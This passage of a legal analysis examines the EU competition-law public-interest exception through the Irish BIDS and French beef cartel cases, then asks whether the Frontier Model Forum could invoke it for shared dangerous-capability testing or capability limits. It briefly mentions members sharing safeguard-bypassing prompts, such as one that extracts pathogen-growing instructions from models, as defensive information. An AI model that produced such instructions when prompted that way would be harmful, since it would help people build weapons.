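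BIDS would pay each departing company an agreed sum and recover the money through a levy on the companies that stayed. The levy would be €2 for each animal up to a company's usual volume and €11 for each one above it. A processor that usually slaughtered 50,000 cattle and raised that to 55,000 would pay €100,000 on the first 50,000 and €55,000 on the extra 5,000.

BIDS told the Irish Competition Authority about the scheme. The authority objected in June 2003 and asked the High Court to stop it. In July 2006 the court refused, because the scheme did not fix prices or share out customers and would leave enough capacity to process all the cattle. The authority appealed, and the Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether the scheme restricted competition by object.

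### Why a crisis in the industry was no defence

BIDS argued that it wanted to make the industry more competitive and that total output would not fall. It added that up to 90% of demand came from outside Ireland and that four big retailers had enough buying power to restrain the processors in the Irish market.

The European Court of Justice held that the scheme restricted competition by object. Even if the processors had only wanted to remedy a crisis, their motive was "irrelevant for the purposes of applying" Article 101(1), then Article 81(1). BIDS could raise such points only under what is now Article 101(3).

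Without the scheme, a processor that wanted higher profits would have had to compete harder or merge with a rival. The scheme let the companies avoid both and share the cost of reducing the number of competitors. The €11 levy discouraged them from taking market share from one another. The limits on selling plants kept out newcomers, who could otherwise have bought an existing slaughterhouse for much less than it cost to build one.

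Trstenjak called the arrangement the "buying off" of competition. She also doubted that it would leave the most efficient plants open. A company with one modern plant and one outdated plant could not close only the old one, because the scheme required it to leave the industry altogether or keep both open.

### Whether *Wouters* could have helped the processors

BIDS's argument resembled the public-interest exception: it called the removal of overcapacity a "legitimate objective" and said the levies and the restrictions on plants were necessary to achieve it. But neither the European Court of Justice's judgment nor Trstenjak's Opinion records a plea based on *Wouters*, which Trstenjak cited only in a footnote, as an example of ancillary restrictions. The Irish High Court's *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2006) lists *Wouters* next to cases on what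 counts as an undertaking, so the parties may have cited it on that point. The Irish case is therefore not a ruling on who may invoke the exception.

Trstenjak's account of ancillary restrictions suggests why the plea would have been difficult. She accepted that a restriction can fall outside the prohibition if it is necessary for a main aim that is neutral or favourable to competition. The Dutch Bar's main aim was to protect professional ethics, which a bar can do without reducing the number of law firms. BIDS wanted to make processors more profitable by removing a quarter of their capacity, and Trstenjak thought this aim inevitably restricted competition.

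Suppose the slaughterhouses had instead agreed to test every carcass for disease, and a few small plants had closed because they could not afford to. Food safety would have been the main aim, and the loss of capacity would have been a side effect. The association would still have had to prove that the tests were necessary, but it could have presented a recognisable public-interest argument.

BIDS would face two obstacles if it pleaded the exception today. The exception does not cover restrictions by object, and under *RRC Sports* a purely economic aim does not qualify. According to Wolters Kluwer, the European Commission had already refused to accept the protection of financial interests as a legitimate objective in its decision on the skating union, and had treated the prevention of free-riding only as a possible efficiency. A minister's support for BIDS would not remove either obstacle.

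The official study could have been more useful under Article 101(3), where cost savings count. In *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society Ltd and Another* (2009), the Irish Supreme Court sent the case back to the High Court for a fuller analysis of that exemption. The Supreme Court was sympathetic, describing the scheme as far removed from more objectionable cartels and noting that BIDS had dealt openly with the authority. BIDS would have had to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefits, but not the exact value of that share.

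The High Court never decided whether BIDS could show this. According to the CCPC's *Agreements to reduce capacity in the Irish Beef processing industry are prohibited*, the European Commission submitted observations in 2010, only the fourth time it had intervened in this way before a national court. In January 2011 BIDS withdrew its claim to the exemption and agreed to pay a substantial part of the Irish competition authority's costs.

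### The French price agreement

The French federations acted in a more urgent crisis. From October 2000 several Member States discovered new cases of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", and people bought less beef. French farmers received much lower prices for their cattle, although shop prices stayed fairly stable. The EU bought cattle and carcasses to support the market, but the farmers thought this was not enough. In the autumn of 2001 groups of farmers blockaded slaughterhouses and illegally stopped lorries to check where the meat came from. They demanded that slaughterers suspend imports and pay prices set by the farmers' unions.

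In *FNCBV v Commission* (2006), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) describes the agreement that followed. On 24 October 2001, after the meeting requested by the agriculture minister, four farmers' federations and two slaughterers' federations agreed to suspend beef imports temporarily and to set minimum prices for cows from dairy and breeding herds. The suspension protected the minimum prices, because slaughterers could otherwise have bought cheaper beef abroad.

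The agreement was due to last until the end of November. When the European Commission warned the federations that they seemed to be breaking competition law, they replied that they would not extend it. But the Commission found that they had continued it orally and in secret, and that it had effects until at least 11 January 2002.

In April 2003 the Commission fined the six federations a total of €16.68 million. The share of the main farmers' union, the Fédération nationale des syndicats d'exploitants agricoles (FNSEA), was €12 million. The Commission had increased the fines of three farmers' federations by 30% because their members had used violence to force the slaughterers to agree. It had then cut every fine by 60% because of the crisis in the industry.

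The Court of First Instance increased that reduction to 70%. This cut FNSEA's fine to €9 million (Mazák, 2008, *Opinion of Advocate General Mazák*). According to the court's 2006 press release, the total fines for the five federations whose cases it decided fell from €15.96 million to €11.97 million. The court had dismissed the sixth federation's case as inadmissible.

### How Article 101 applied to the unions

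The farmers' federations first denied that they were associations of undertakings, since their members were other unions and federations rather than businesses. The Court of First Instance rejected this argument because the federations' indirect members were farmers, who sold cattle for money, and the federations had made the agreement on the farmers' behalf. A trade association therefore cannot avoid Article 101 by admitting only other associations as members.

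The federations also said that they had only recommended prices and could not force their members to follow them. The court found that the text set minimum prices, and that Article 101(1) applies even if an association has no power to compel its members. Voluntary associations often have little such power. On the looser version of regulatory ancillarity, under which a body must at least regulate its field in practice, this weakness would also make the public-interest exception harder to invoke.

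Trade union status did not exempt the agreement either. Collective agreements between employers and workers on pay and conditions fall outside Article 101(1), but slaughterers do not employ farmers, so the court treated the agreement as a commercial one between two stages of the beef supply chain. Unions could still defend farmers' interests in other ways.

### The plea based on *Wouters*

The French federations cited *Wouters* for the principle that some agreements restricting the parties' freedom of action escape the prohibition. They argued that even an agreement with an anticompetitive object could escape it if the restrictions were necessary to protect other objectives and did not eliminate all competition. They said the Commission should have applied this test before condemning the agreement. They also argued that farmers were selling cattle below the cost of production, even after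 public aid, and risked going out of business.

The Court of First Instance called the reference to *Wouters* "irrelevant". It said that *Wouters* concerned a professional association's regulation of how lawyers practise and organise their profession, and that the facts and legal problems were not comparable. The court did not examine objective, necessity or proportionality.

This answer can be read as a ruling on who may use the exception, since the court mentioned that a professional association had made the rule in *Wouters*. It can equally be read more narrowly, to mean that a price agreement has little in common with a rule of professional conduct. The court did not say that the federations failed because they lacked a statutory power, so its answer gives Janssen and Kloosterhuis only weak support. The parties had argued the case in May 2006, two months before *Meca-Medina* extended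 the reasoning in *Wouters* to a private sports body.

None of the grounds of appeal that Mazák lists relies on *Wouters*, so the Court of Justice was not asked to settle the point. The federation of slaughtering cooperatives did argue that the agreement made up for the failure of the EU authorities and had benefited consumers. Mazák thought the lower court had taken the crisis into account and was still right to find an anticompetitive object. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 December 2008 (European Commission, 2008).

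The federations would also lose today, but for a clearer reason. They fixed minimum prices and shut out imports, which are restrictions by object, so the exception would be unavailable whatever the federations' legal status. The 2006 judgment is therefore poor evidence of how a court would treat a voluntary association whose agreement restricted competition only by effect.

### What a minister's encouragement is worth

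The French farmers' federations also presented their agreement as a kind of public regulation. They said that the state and the farming unions had traditionally managed agriculture together, and that the minister had instigated the agreement and told Parliament he supported the progress towards it. France intervened in court on their side, but its representatives said at the hearing that joint management meant giving the unions seats on advisory bodies and did not cover the agreement.

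The Court of First Instance held that Article 101 applies even if national authorities knew about, authorised or encouraged the conduct. A minister who asks businesses to reach an agreement has not decided its terms. The federations were in a weaker position than the Italian haulage committee, which failed the public-authority test even though it had a task under the law.

The federations said they had based their minimum prices on those the EU paid when it bought up beef. This was true for cows of average or poor quality, but the federations had set appreciably higher prices for the best cows, which made up about 30% of those slaughtered in 2001. The court added that an agreement to charge a public price is still price-fixing. An authority supports the market by buying surplus beef at a certain price, but competitors who adopt that price as their minimum stop bargaining over it.

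Trstenjak reached a similar conclusion about Ireland. The government had helped pay for the study and the task force had called on processors to act on it, but she did not consider this state compulsion. The processors could have ignored the recommendation or followed it separately, each deciding for itself whether to close a plant.

Government encouragement can reduce a fine. The Commission cut the fine of the federation of slaughtering cooperatives by 30% because the French minister had intervened forcefully in favour of the agreement, and by another 30% because farmers had blockaded its members' premises. The Lithuanian notaries also paid less because their minister had not objected. In both cases the authority still found an infringement and treated the government's attitude as a reason for leniency.

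The beef cases also illustrate Monti's objection to Emiliou's idea that "simple tolerance" could count as public acceptance of a body's self-regulation. The French minister did more than tolerate the price agreement, but he did not make the federations the regulators of the beef market. A court that had to look for public acceptance would need to distinguish a government that accepts a body as the regulator of a field from one that wants a particular dispute to end.

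The Court of First Instance also said that the failure of government measures did not entitle private operators to take over the rights of public authorities. Read broadly, this would prevent any association from regulating where the state had not. The same court had suggested something similar about FIFA in *Piau* a year earlier. *ROGON* has since made the broad reading hard to maintain, because the German football association could invoke the exception for rules that no legislature had authorised. The statement still applies to businesses that respond to a weak public policy by fixing prices.

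### Other attempts to extend the exception

The French federations' plea is the closest known precedent for a voluntary trade association. Wolters Kluwer counted only six Court of Justice rulings on the exception before December 2023. *Wouters*, *Meca-Medina*, *API*, *CHEZ* and the judgments on the Portuguese accountants and Italian geologists would account for all six, and none of them concerns a voluntary trade association. The main judgments since then have mostly concerned sport and the legal professions.

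Companies acting without an association have fared no better than the farmers. *Lupin* concerned a patent settlement between drug companies in which one side agreed not to challenge the patent or market its product. According to Wolters Kluwer, the General Court held that these promises were not ancillary restrictions because the settlement aimed to exclude a competitor from the market, and that *Wouters* was unavailable for the same reason. The court relied on the settlement's purpose rather than on the fact that drug companies are not regulators. This suggests that private companies might succeed in invoking *Wouters* for a different kind of agreement, although *Lupin* does not establish that they would.

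Sustainability agreements are the most likely candidates for the exception. The Dutch competition authority's draft guidelines had left that possibility open, but Wolters Kluwer observed that the Court's 2023 judgments could exclude agreements on sustainability standards because they emphasised professional and sporting associations. *CD Tondela* and *ROGON* have since weakened that objection by stating the exception for agreements between undertakings as well. If detergent makers agreed to stop using a chemical that poisons rivers, they could argue that the exception covered their agreement. They would still have to show that the agreement did not restrict competition by object, and that protecting rivers required a common ban rather than, for example, a label that let customers choose.

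## The Frontier Model Forum's claim to the exception

The French farmers had fixed prices, so their defeat does not settle how a court would treat a voluntary association's rule on public safety. The Frontier Model Forum could adopt such a rule. Its members develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and it works mainly on the risk that people will use those models to make weapons or attack computer systems. Since *ROGON*, the Forum has had a credible argument that it could plead the public-interest exception without a public mandate. But it has never governed AI as the football federations govern football, and a court might hold that against it.

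### What the Forum is

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's news archive. The Forum describes itself on its governance page, *Our mission*, as a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. It identifies best practices for AI safety, supports research and helps companies and governments share information about risks. It says it does not lobby.

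The members control the Forum. Their fees fund it, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The governance page mentions no independent board members and gives no voting rules. The founders had planned for more outside influence. In their launch announcement, *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The 2024 version of the Forum's *Our mission* still said that a global advisory board would inform the work, but by September 2026 the page no longer mentioned one.

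Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company seeking admission to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The company must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, support outside research, and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years. Its internal safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a model's deployment. Each company runs these reviews itself, so the admission criteria do not let the Forum block or delay any company's model.

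The Forum often uses the word "mandate", describing three "core mandates" and saying that it "was given a mandate" at its launch to set up secure ways of sharing information. But the companies that founded it gave it that task, and a public mandate has to come from the law or a public authority. Its clearest link to a government dates from February 2024, when it became a founding member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. Membership lets an organisation contribute to official work but gives it no regulatory task, and is weak evidence that a government accepts the organisation as the regulator of a field.

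The members' main commitment to one another is an information-sharing agreement, which all of them had signed by March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as prompts that get round their safeguards; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. *FMF Information Sharing* listed the same categories in June 2026. None of these documents mentions a fine, a suspension or an expulsion. The full agreement is not public, as a writer on AI safety pointed out in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members would enforce it.

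### Which activities need a justification

The Forum is almost certainly an association of undertakings, because its members sell AI services and its board is made up of their representatives. Its non-profit status doesn't change this, and neither does its American legal form if its decisions affect how the members compete in the EU.

Most of what the Forum is known to do probably needs no justification, because it leaves the members free to compete. A developer can learn from a technical report how others test for biological risks, and can ignore it. Warnings about threats usually don't restrict competition either. For example, if one member discovers a prompt that extracts instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen from several companies' models, it can warn the others and each company can repair its own model without giving up any commercial freedom.

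Information about capabilities is more sensitive. If a member reports that its unreleased model can find software flaws that no public model can, its rivals learn how far ahead the member is and perhaps when it will launch the model. Exchanging such information can itself restrict competition, because it makes rivals' plans easier to predict. The Forum's announcement in March 2025 referred to "capability advances", whereas its *Progress Update* of February 2026 refers to "concerning capabilities". The later wording is safer, because "capability advances" could include progress that is commercially interesting to rivals but not dangerous. The Forum says in the update that its legal and technical arrangements ensure "antitrust compliance", but does not explain how. One way would be for its staff to remove names and dates before passing a report on.

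The members also share information for a purpose that is at least partly commercial. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that they were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in breach of its terms of service and uses them to build a rival model. Sharing the technical signs of such copying may be unobjectionable, but if the members then agreed to refuse service to the same customers, they would be organising a boycott and would need a much stronger justification.

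A company can sell an AI model without belonging to the Forum, so non-membership does not in itself exclude it from the market. That could change if the warnings that members share became so valuable that outsiders' models were noticeably less secure without them. The Forum plans to pilot information-sharing with other frontier developers, which would reduce this problem.

### A testing rule for members

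Suppose the Forum went further and required every member to complete a common set of dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model, using only evaluators it had approved. The tests might measure how much a model helps a beginner to make a pathogen. Members would not need a particular score, so each would still decide for itself whether to release its model.

Three of the Forum's founders are planning something similar through a separate body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the companies hope to launch this body by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors.

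The Forum's rule would be a decision by an association of undertakings, because it would directly govern how members bring their products to market. This would be so even though the Forum appears to have no sanctions. The French farmers' federations had no power over their members, and that did not help their case.

The rule could restrict competition in two markets. Developers compete partly on speed, and if the tests took four weeks, a member whose model was ready on 1 March could not release it until the end of the month. But the delay might be small, since the admission criteria already require members to review the safety of their models. A company that would have spent three of those weeks on its own tests would be delayed by only one week.

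The effect on evaluators would probably be greater. An evaluator without the Forum's approval would lose some of the largest AI developers as customers for these tests at once, and might not survive. The approval requirement is therefore probably harder to defend than the tests.

### Whether the Forum could plead the exception

The Forum could not present the testing rule as an act of the state. Under the public-authority test, a Member State must have conferred the power and kept effective control over its use. No Member State is known to have given the Forum any power, and representatives of its member companies oversee it. A mandate from the US government would not satisfy the test, because the power must come from a Member State.

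This failure leaves the Forum in the same position as the German football association in *ROGON*, which could plead the exception because it had not acted as a public authority.

The Forum's board might adopt the testing rule, or the members might sign a contract with one another and ask the Forum to endorse it. Neither version would be ineligible because of its form alone, since the Court said in *CD Tondela* that the exception covers coordination between an association and its members whatever form it takes.

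The rule would also affect evaluators, who are not members of the Forum, but football agents did not belong to the federations either. Evaluators have a clearer link to the body's core activity than agents did, because they would produce the evidence on which the safety rule depended. They would therefore satisfy even Advocate General Emiliou's stricter proposal that outsiders must have a "direct and significant influence" on that activity.

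Even if the Forum were eligible to plead the exception, its claim would fail if the testing rule restricted competition by object, or if the Forum could not prove that the rule was necessary and proportionate.

### Whether the aim is economic

Under *RRC Sports*, purely economic aims do not count. Preventing a model from helping someone to make a biological weapon is not a purely economic aim, and the Forum's mission page lists biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats among its main concerns. The Forum would have little need to argue that this aim matters to the public, whereas the football bodies had to explain why the conduct of agents or the stability of squads did.

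The reason for making the tests common to all members is more awkward. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the familiar worry that commercial pressure will cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. A developer that spends four weeks on tests may lose customers to one that spends four days, so each has a reason to test less than it thinks wise. A common rule removes the disadvantage of testing for longer.

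The processors in the Irish beef case also wanted relief from competitive pressure, and a competition authority would notice the resemblance. The Forum should answer that its aim is public safety, and that the race between AI companies prevents any one of them from achieving it alone. To show that cooperation is necessary for this reason, the Forum would need evidence that members had shortened or skipped tests because of their rivals. If the Forum argued instead that members deserved protection from the cost of being careful, it would turn its best argument into an economic one.

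Other plausible reasons for the rule would not qualify for the exception. Common tests might be cheaper than six separate sets, and customers might trust the results more. Those benefits would be considered under the exemption in Article 101(3), where the companies would have to show that consumers received a fair share. The exemption is poorly suited to the safety aim, because many of the people at risk from a pathogen would never have used the model. The exception is therefore very important to the Forum, because it allows a court to consider protection for people who are not the members' customers.

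### How the members' interests would count

The football clubs also had money at stake, and that did not disqualify them. Under *RRC Sports*, however, national judges must check whether a body has diverted its rules from their public aims to economic ones. In the Forum's case, the judges would look closely at the choice of evaluators, because members would be approving the firms that test the members' products.

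An evaluator might charge €400,000 per model and have found problems that delayed two members' launches. The members would then have a commercial reason to prefer a cheaper, less demanding firm. If their representatives refused to approve the strict evaluator, they would both harm competition and make the tests worse. Larger members might be tempted instead to favour tests so expensive that a smaller rival would struggle to pay for them.

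Before using such a power, the Forum would need the safeguards that the Court required of the skating and football federations, such as published criteria and access to a court for rejected evaluators. The cases do not require an independent approval committee, but the Forum would be wise to set one up. Its current board is a weakness here, and the advisory board the founders promised would not have fixed this, because an adviser cannot overrule the members.

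Every rival would also learn of a launch in advance if a member had to register its model six weeks before release and the board could see the register. The Portuguese accountants' order learned about commercial trainers' courses in much the same way. The Forum could have the evaluator report test results only to the developer and to a small staff bound by confidentiality. It would then know that the tests had taken place without telling competitors when to expect a product.

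The reported work on distillation would probably also come up in court. It is evidence that members use the Forum for more than public safety, so a judge could fairly ask them to prove which purpose a new rule served. It does not show that the testing rule is a pretext, and companies may defend themselves against copying.

### Why the Forum might succeed

The Forum's best argument is that the Court let the German football association plead the exception even though no legislature had authorised it to regulate agents. FIFA could also plead it without a mandate in *RRC Sports*. If a federation that sets rules for agents' pay did not need a mandate, it is hard to see why an association that wants to test models for dangerous capabilities should need one. The Court's general statement of the exception is not confined to sport.

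*CD Tondela* also helps the Forum's claim, because the Portuguese clubs were ordinary competitors in the market for players and made a single agreement in an emergency. The Forum, which has existed since 2023 and has staff, admission criteria and a standing arrangement for sharing information, looks more like a regulator than the clubs did. The clubs had their league's support, but the Court did not say that the exception depended on the league's regulatory authority.

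Even Emiliou's requirement of public acceptance might not exclude the Forum, since he thought "simple tolerance" could be enough. Governments know about the Forum, and the US government admitted it to an official consortium. The Forum could therefore say that authorities have tolerated its work for three years, although it has not had a binding testing rule for them to tolerate.

### Why it might fail

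The looser reading of regulatory ancillarity requires a body to regulate its field in practice, which the Forum does not do. An AI developer that disliked the Forum's tests could leave and release its model the next day. The football bodies already governed their field, and a club that rejected the German association's rules could not carry on in the professional leagues.

Easy exit also weakens the rule, because the tests would protect the public only from the models of companies that chose to remain members, and a company with a worrying model might be the most likely to leave. The Forum could fairly reply that easy exit makes the restriction milder for developers, who would be under little compulsion. But evaluators would still lose customers for as long as the large companies stayed.

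The wording of the football judgments would allow a court to distinguish the Forum from a sports body. The Court's answer in *ROGON* concerned rules "adopted by a sports federation", and the passage in *CD Tondela* mentions endorsement by a "competent national sporting association". No ruling has applied the exception to an ordinary industry group, and the French farmers failed when they tried to use it.

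A court could also find that AI developers do not depend on one another as football clubs do, because a developer would do very well without competitors, while a club needs opponents to have anything to sell. A disaster involving one model could destroy public confidence in all of them, but companies in most dangerous industries share that kind of risk, so it is unlikely to be enough.

The Forum's own members do not seem to regard it as their field's regulator either. When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted common standards, they reportedly planned a new authority instead of using the Forum. They based the plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, but the new body would have no government oversight. Stan reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and that the plan stalled when a draft White House order won too little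 support inside the administration. The same week, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, so it is not obvious that they accept self-regulation by the industry.

These objections are serious, but most of them concern how far a court should trust the Forum and do not identify a condition in the Court's test that it fails. The conditions the Court listed in *ROGON* do not include long-accepted authority over a field. A national court would therefore probably let the Forum plead the exception for the testing rule, perhaps after asking the Court of Justice whether the football cases apply. The Forum's evidence would then matter more because its authority is weak. The football association could point to decades of experience with agents. The Forum, which has no comparable record, would have to show that common tests reduce a real danger and that its list of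 evaluators is necessary to make them reliable.

The list might not be necessary for the tests. If the Forum published a standard and let members use any evaluator that met it, the rule would restrict competition less and might protect the public just as well. To defend the list, the Forum could try to prove that some evaluators falsely claim to meet such a standard, or that only a few can handle dangerous biological information securely.

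### A debate mostly about American law

The legal debate about safety cooperation between AI companies mostly concerns US antitrust law. Felstead considers how US policy could accommodate joint safety testing, information-sharing and pooled resources without giving up the core principles of competition. An analysis in Lawfare argues that even the perception of legal risk can deter cautious companies from cooperating. It suggests that Congress could create safe harbours, perhaps modelled on the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

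The point about deterrence applies in Europe too. A member's lawyer who reads *ROGON* and *CD Tondela* will find an arguable defence for the testing rule but no precedent that covers it, and may advise the company to stay out. The American remedy, an exemption from Congress, would not protect the Forum in Europe, because Article 101 applies to coordination that restricts competition within the EU, even if the companies are American. A Member State could not grant an exemption either, because national law cannot set aside the Treaty. The Forum could ask the European Commission for informal guidance before adopting the rule. This would give it less certainty than a safe harbour, but the Forum would at least have to describe the rule and its evidence to someone other than its members.

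The companies have discussed competition law mainly in connection with slowing AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). He wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. Both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Four consumers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026)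 describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to protect their own position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. These critics may be wrong about the companies' motives, but a European court would have to consider the same suspicion. The court would also more readily accept that a testing rule serves the public than that an agreement to slow down does, because companies that slow down together save money without losing customers to one another.

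### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that would go well beyond a testing rule. He published OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. This loss, which researchers often express as "perplexity", measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal as one in which labs could "individually" adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor what its models do well enough.

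On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

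Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve and saying he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss may differ considerably in what they can do.

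Under competition law, whether labs act "individually" or "agree" matters more than which measure they choose. If OpenAI decided by itself to stop at a certain loss until it could monitor its models better, that would be an independent business decision and would need no exception. If it promised to stop provided that Anthropic did the same, and Anthropic accepted, the two would be coordinating even without a signed document. Pachocki's phrase "common limits" could describe either case. Labs that adopt the same limit shortly after a rival publicly proposed it would have some trouble proving that they acted independently.

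In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules are necessary so that cautious labs do not fall behind, and said that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". This helps OpenAI's case as evidence that a single company cannot stay careful for long, but hurts it by admitting that the shared rule would relieve the companies of competitive pressure. They also wrote that competition drives progress and gives people choice, which a competition authority could cite against OpenAI.

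If the Forum adopted capability limits, its main difficulty would probably be that the agreement might be a restriction by object, rather than that the Forum lacks a mandate. Under the testing rule, a developer may release any model once it has completed the tests. A capability limit would stop the developer from building or releasing a better model until it met a common standard, and Article 101(1) expressly mentions limits on technical development. No body can rely on the exception for a restriction by object, whether or not it has a mandate.

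The labs could also agree on limits without the Forum, but their position would be weaker because no association would be backing them. The Forum's endorsement would bring them closer to the position of the Portuguese clubs, but perhaps not much closer, since the clubs' league organised the competition that their agreement was meant to protect. The planned Standards Authority might eventually be a better sponsor if most developers joined it and it applied its standards consistently, but in its first year it would have even less of a record than the Forum.

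## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI as a source of public mandate

Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts wrote the code under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has found it adequate. A company that follows it can therefore point to an official standard, which the Forum cannot provide. But the code gives the companies no power to make rules for one another or anyone else, so it would do little to justify a restrictive agreement between them.

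### How the code came about

Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that help companies apply the Act. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission and legally counts as the Commission. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Article 55 applies only to the most advanced models, whose providers must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

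According to the European Commission, drafting began in September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, followed by work in four groups. Providers also had their own workshops with the independent chairs and vice-chairs because the code was mainly addressed to them (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). This gave them better access than most participants. But 13 independent experts, not the providers, wrote the final text, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

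The code appeared on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Another developer, xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, the Forum's remaining member, is not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had announced it would not sign.

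### What signing changes

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw at any time. In supervising signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. Other providers must show compliance with the Act by other means, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. However, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following the code creates no presumption of conformity, so a company could carry out every measure and still, in principle, breach the Act.

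*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for breaches. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

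A week before these powers took effect, the EU amended Article 56. The original text allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act (a binding measure that puts a law into effect) and give it "general validity" in the EU. The Act did not define that phrase, but approval would have been the most direct way to turn a voluntary code into something like official regulation. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed this power. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate, and must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the Member States.

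### Would the code pass the public-authority test?

The Court of Justice developed the public-authority test in disputes about national regulators. A body passes if it acts under a power conferred on it, in the general interest and under effective public control. The code itself meets this test fairly well.

Its authors were independent experts, unlike the industry representatives on the Italian haulage committee, although AI companies could press their views on the chairs.

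The public-interest criteria are also more precise than the brief mention of road safety in the Italian law. Under Article 56, measures against systemic risk must be proportionate and reflect the severity and probability of the risk. The AI Office and the Board must also "aim to ensure" that a code takes account of everyone concerned, including the people AI affects, though a court might think this wording left the drafters considerable discretion.

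The Commission makes the final decision on whether the code is adequate. If it finds the code inadequate, it can set common rules itself by an implementing act. This is stronger control than the Lithuanian justice minister had over the notaries' fee decisions. The main weakness is that the Commission cannot make the code binding on companies that have not signed it.

The code would therefore be difficult to challenge as an agreement between AI companies, but its signatories cannot rely on its public character to justify rules of their own. Article 56 allows providers to take part in drafting the code, sign it and report on their progress. It does not empower them to adopt further rules or penalise anyone who ignores the code. The Forum has even less to rely on, because only providers can sign, and the signatures of five of its members do not give the association a public task.

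### A test built for Member States

A court would probably apply the same elements to a power conferred by the EU, though no judgment discussed here settles the point. Read literally, the test excludes such a power, because *ROGON* refers to a regulatory power conferred by a *Member State*. But the reason for the test is that Article 101(1) applies to what businesses decide, and a decision by the Commission is no more the companies' own than a decision by an Italian minister. The Court had no need to mention EU institutions, since the bodies in those cases claimed their powers under national law.

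The answer matters because a Member State probably could not supply the missing mandate. A recital to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models under the Act. If France appointed the Forum to check whether developers complied with Article 55, it would be delegating a power it does not have.

An EU mandate would also be harder to challenge than a national one. When Bulgaria made lawyers' minimum fees binding, national judges had to refuse to apply the Bulgarian law. They could not set aside an act of the Commission in the same way, so a challenger would have to get the EU courts to declare it invalid.

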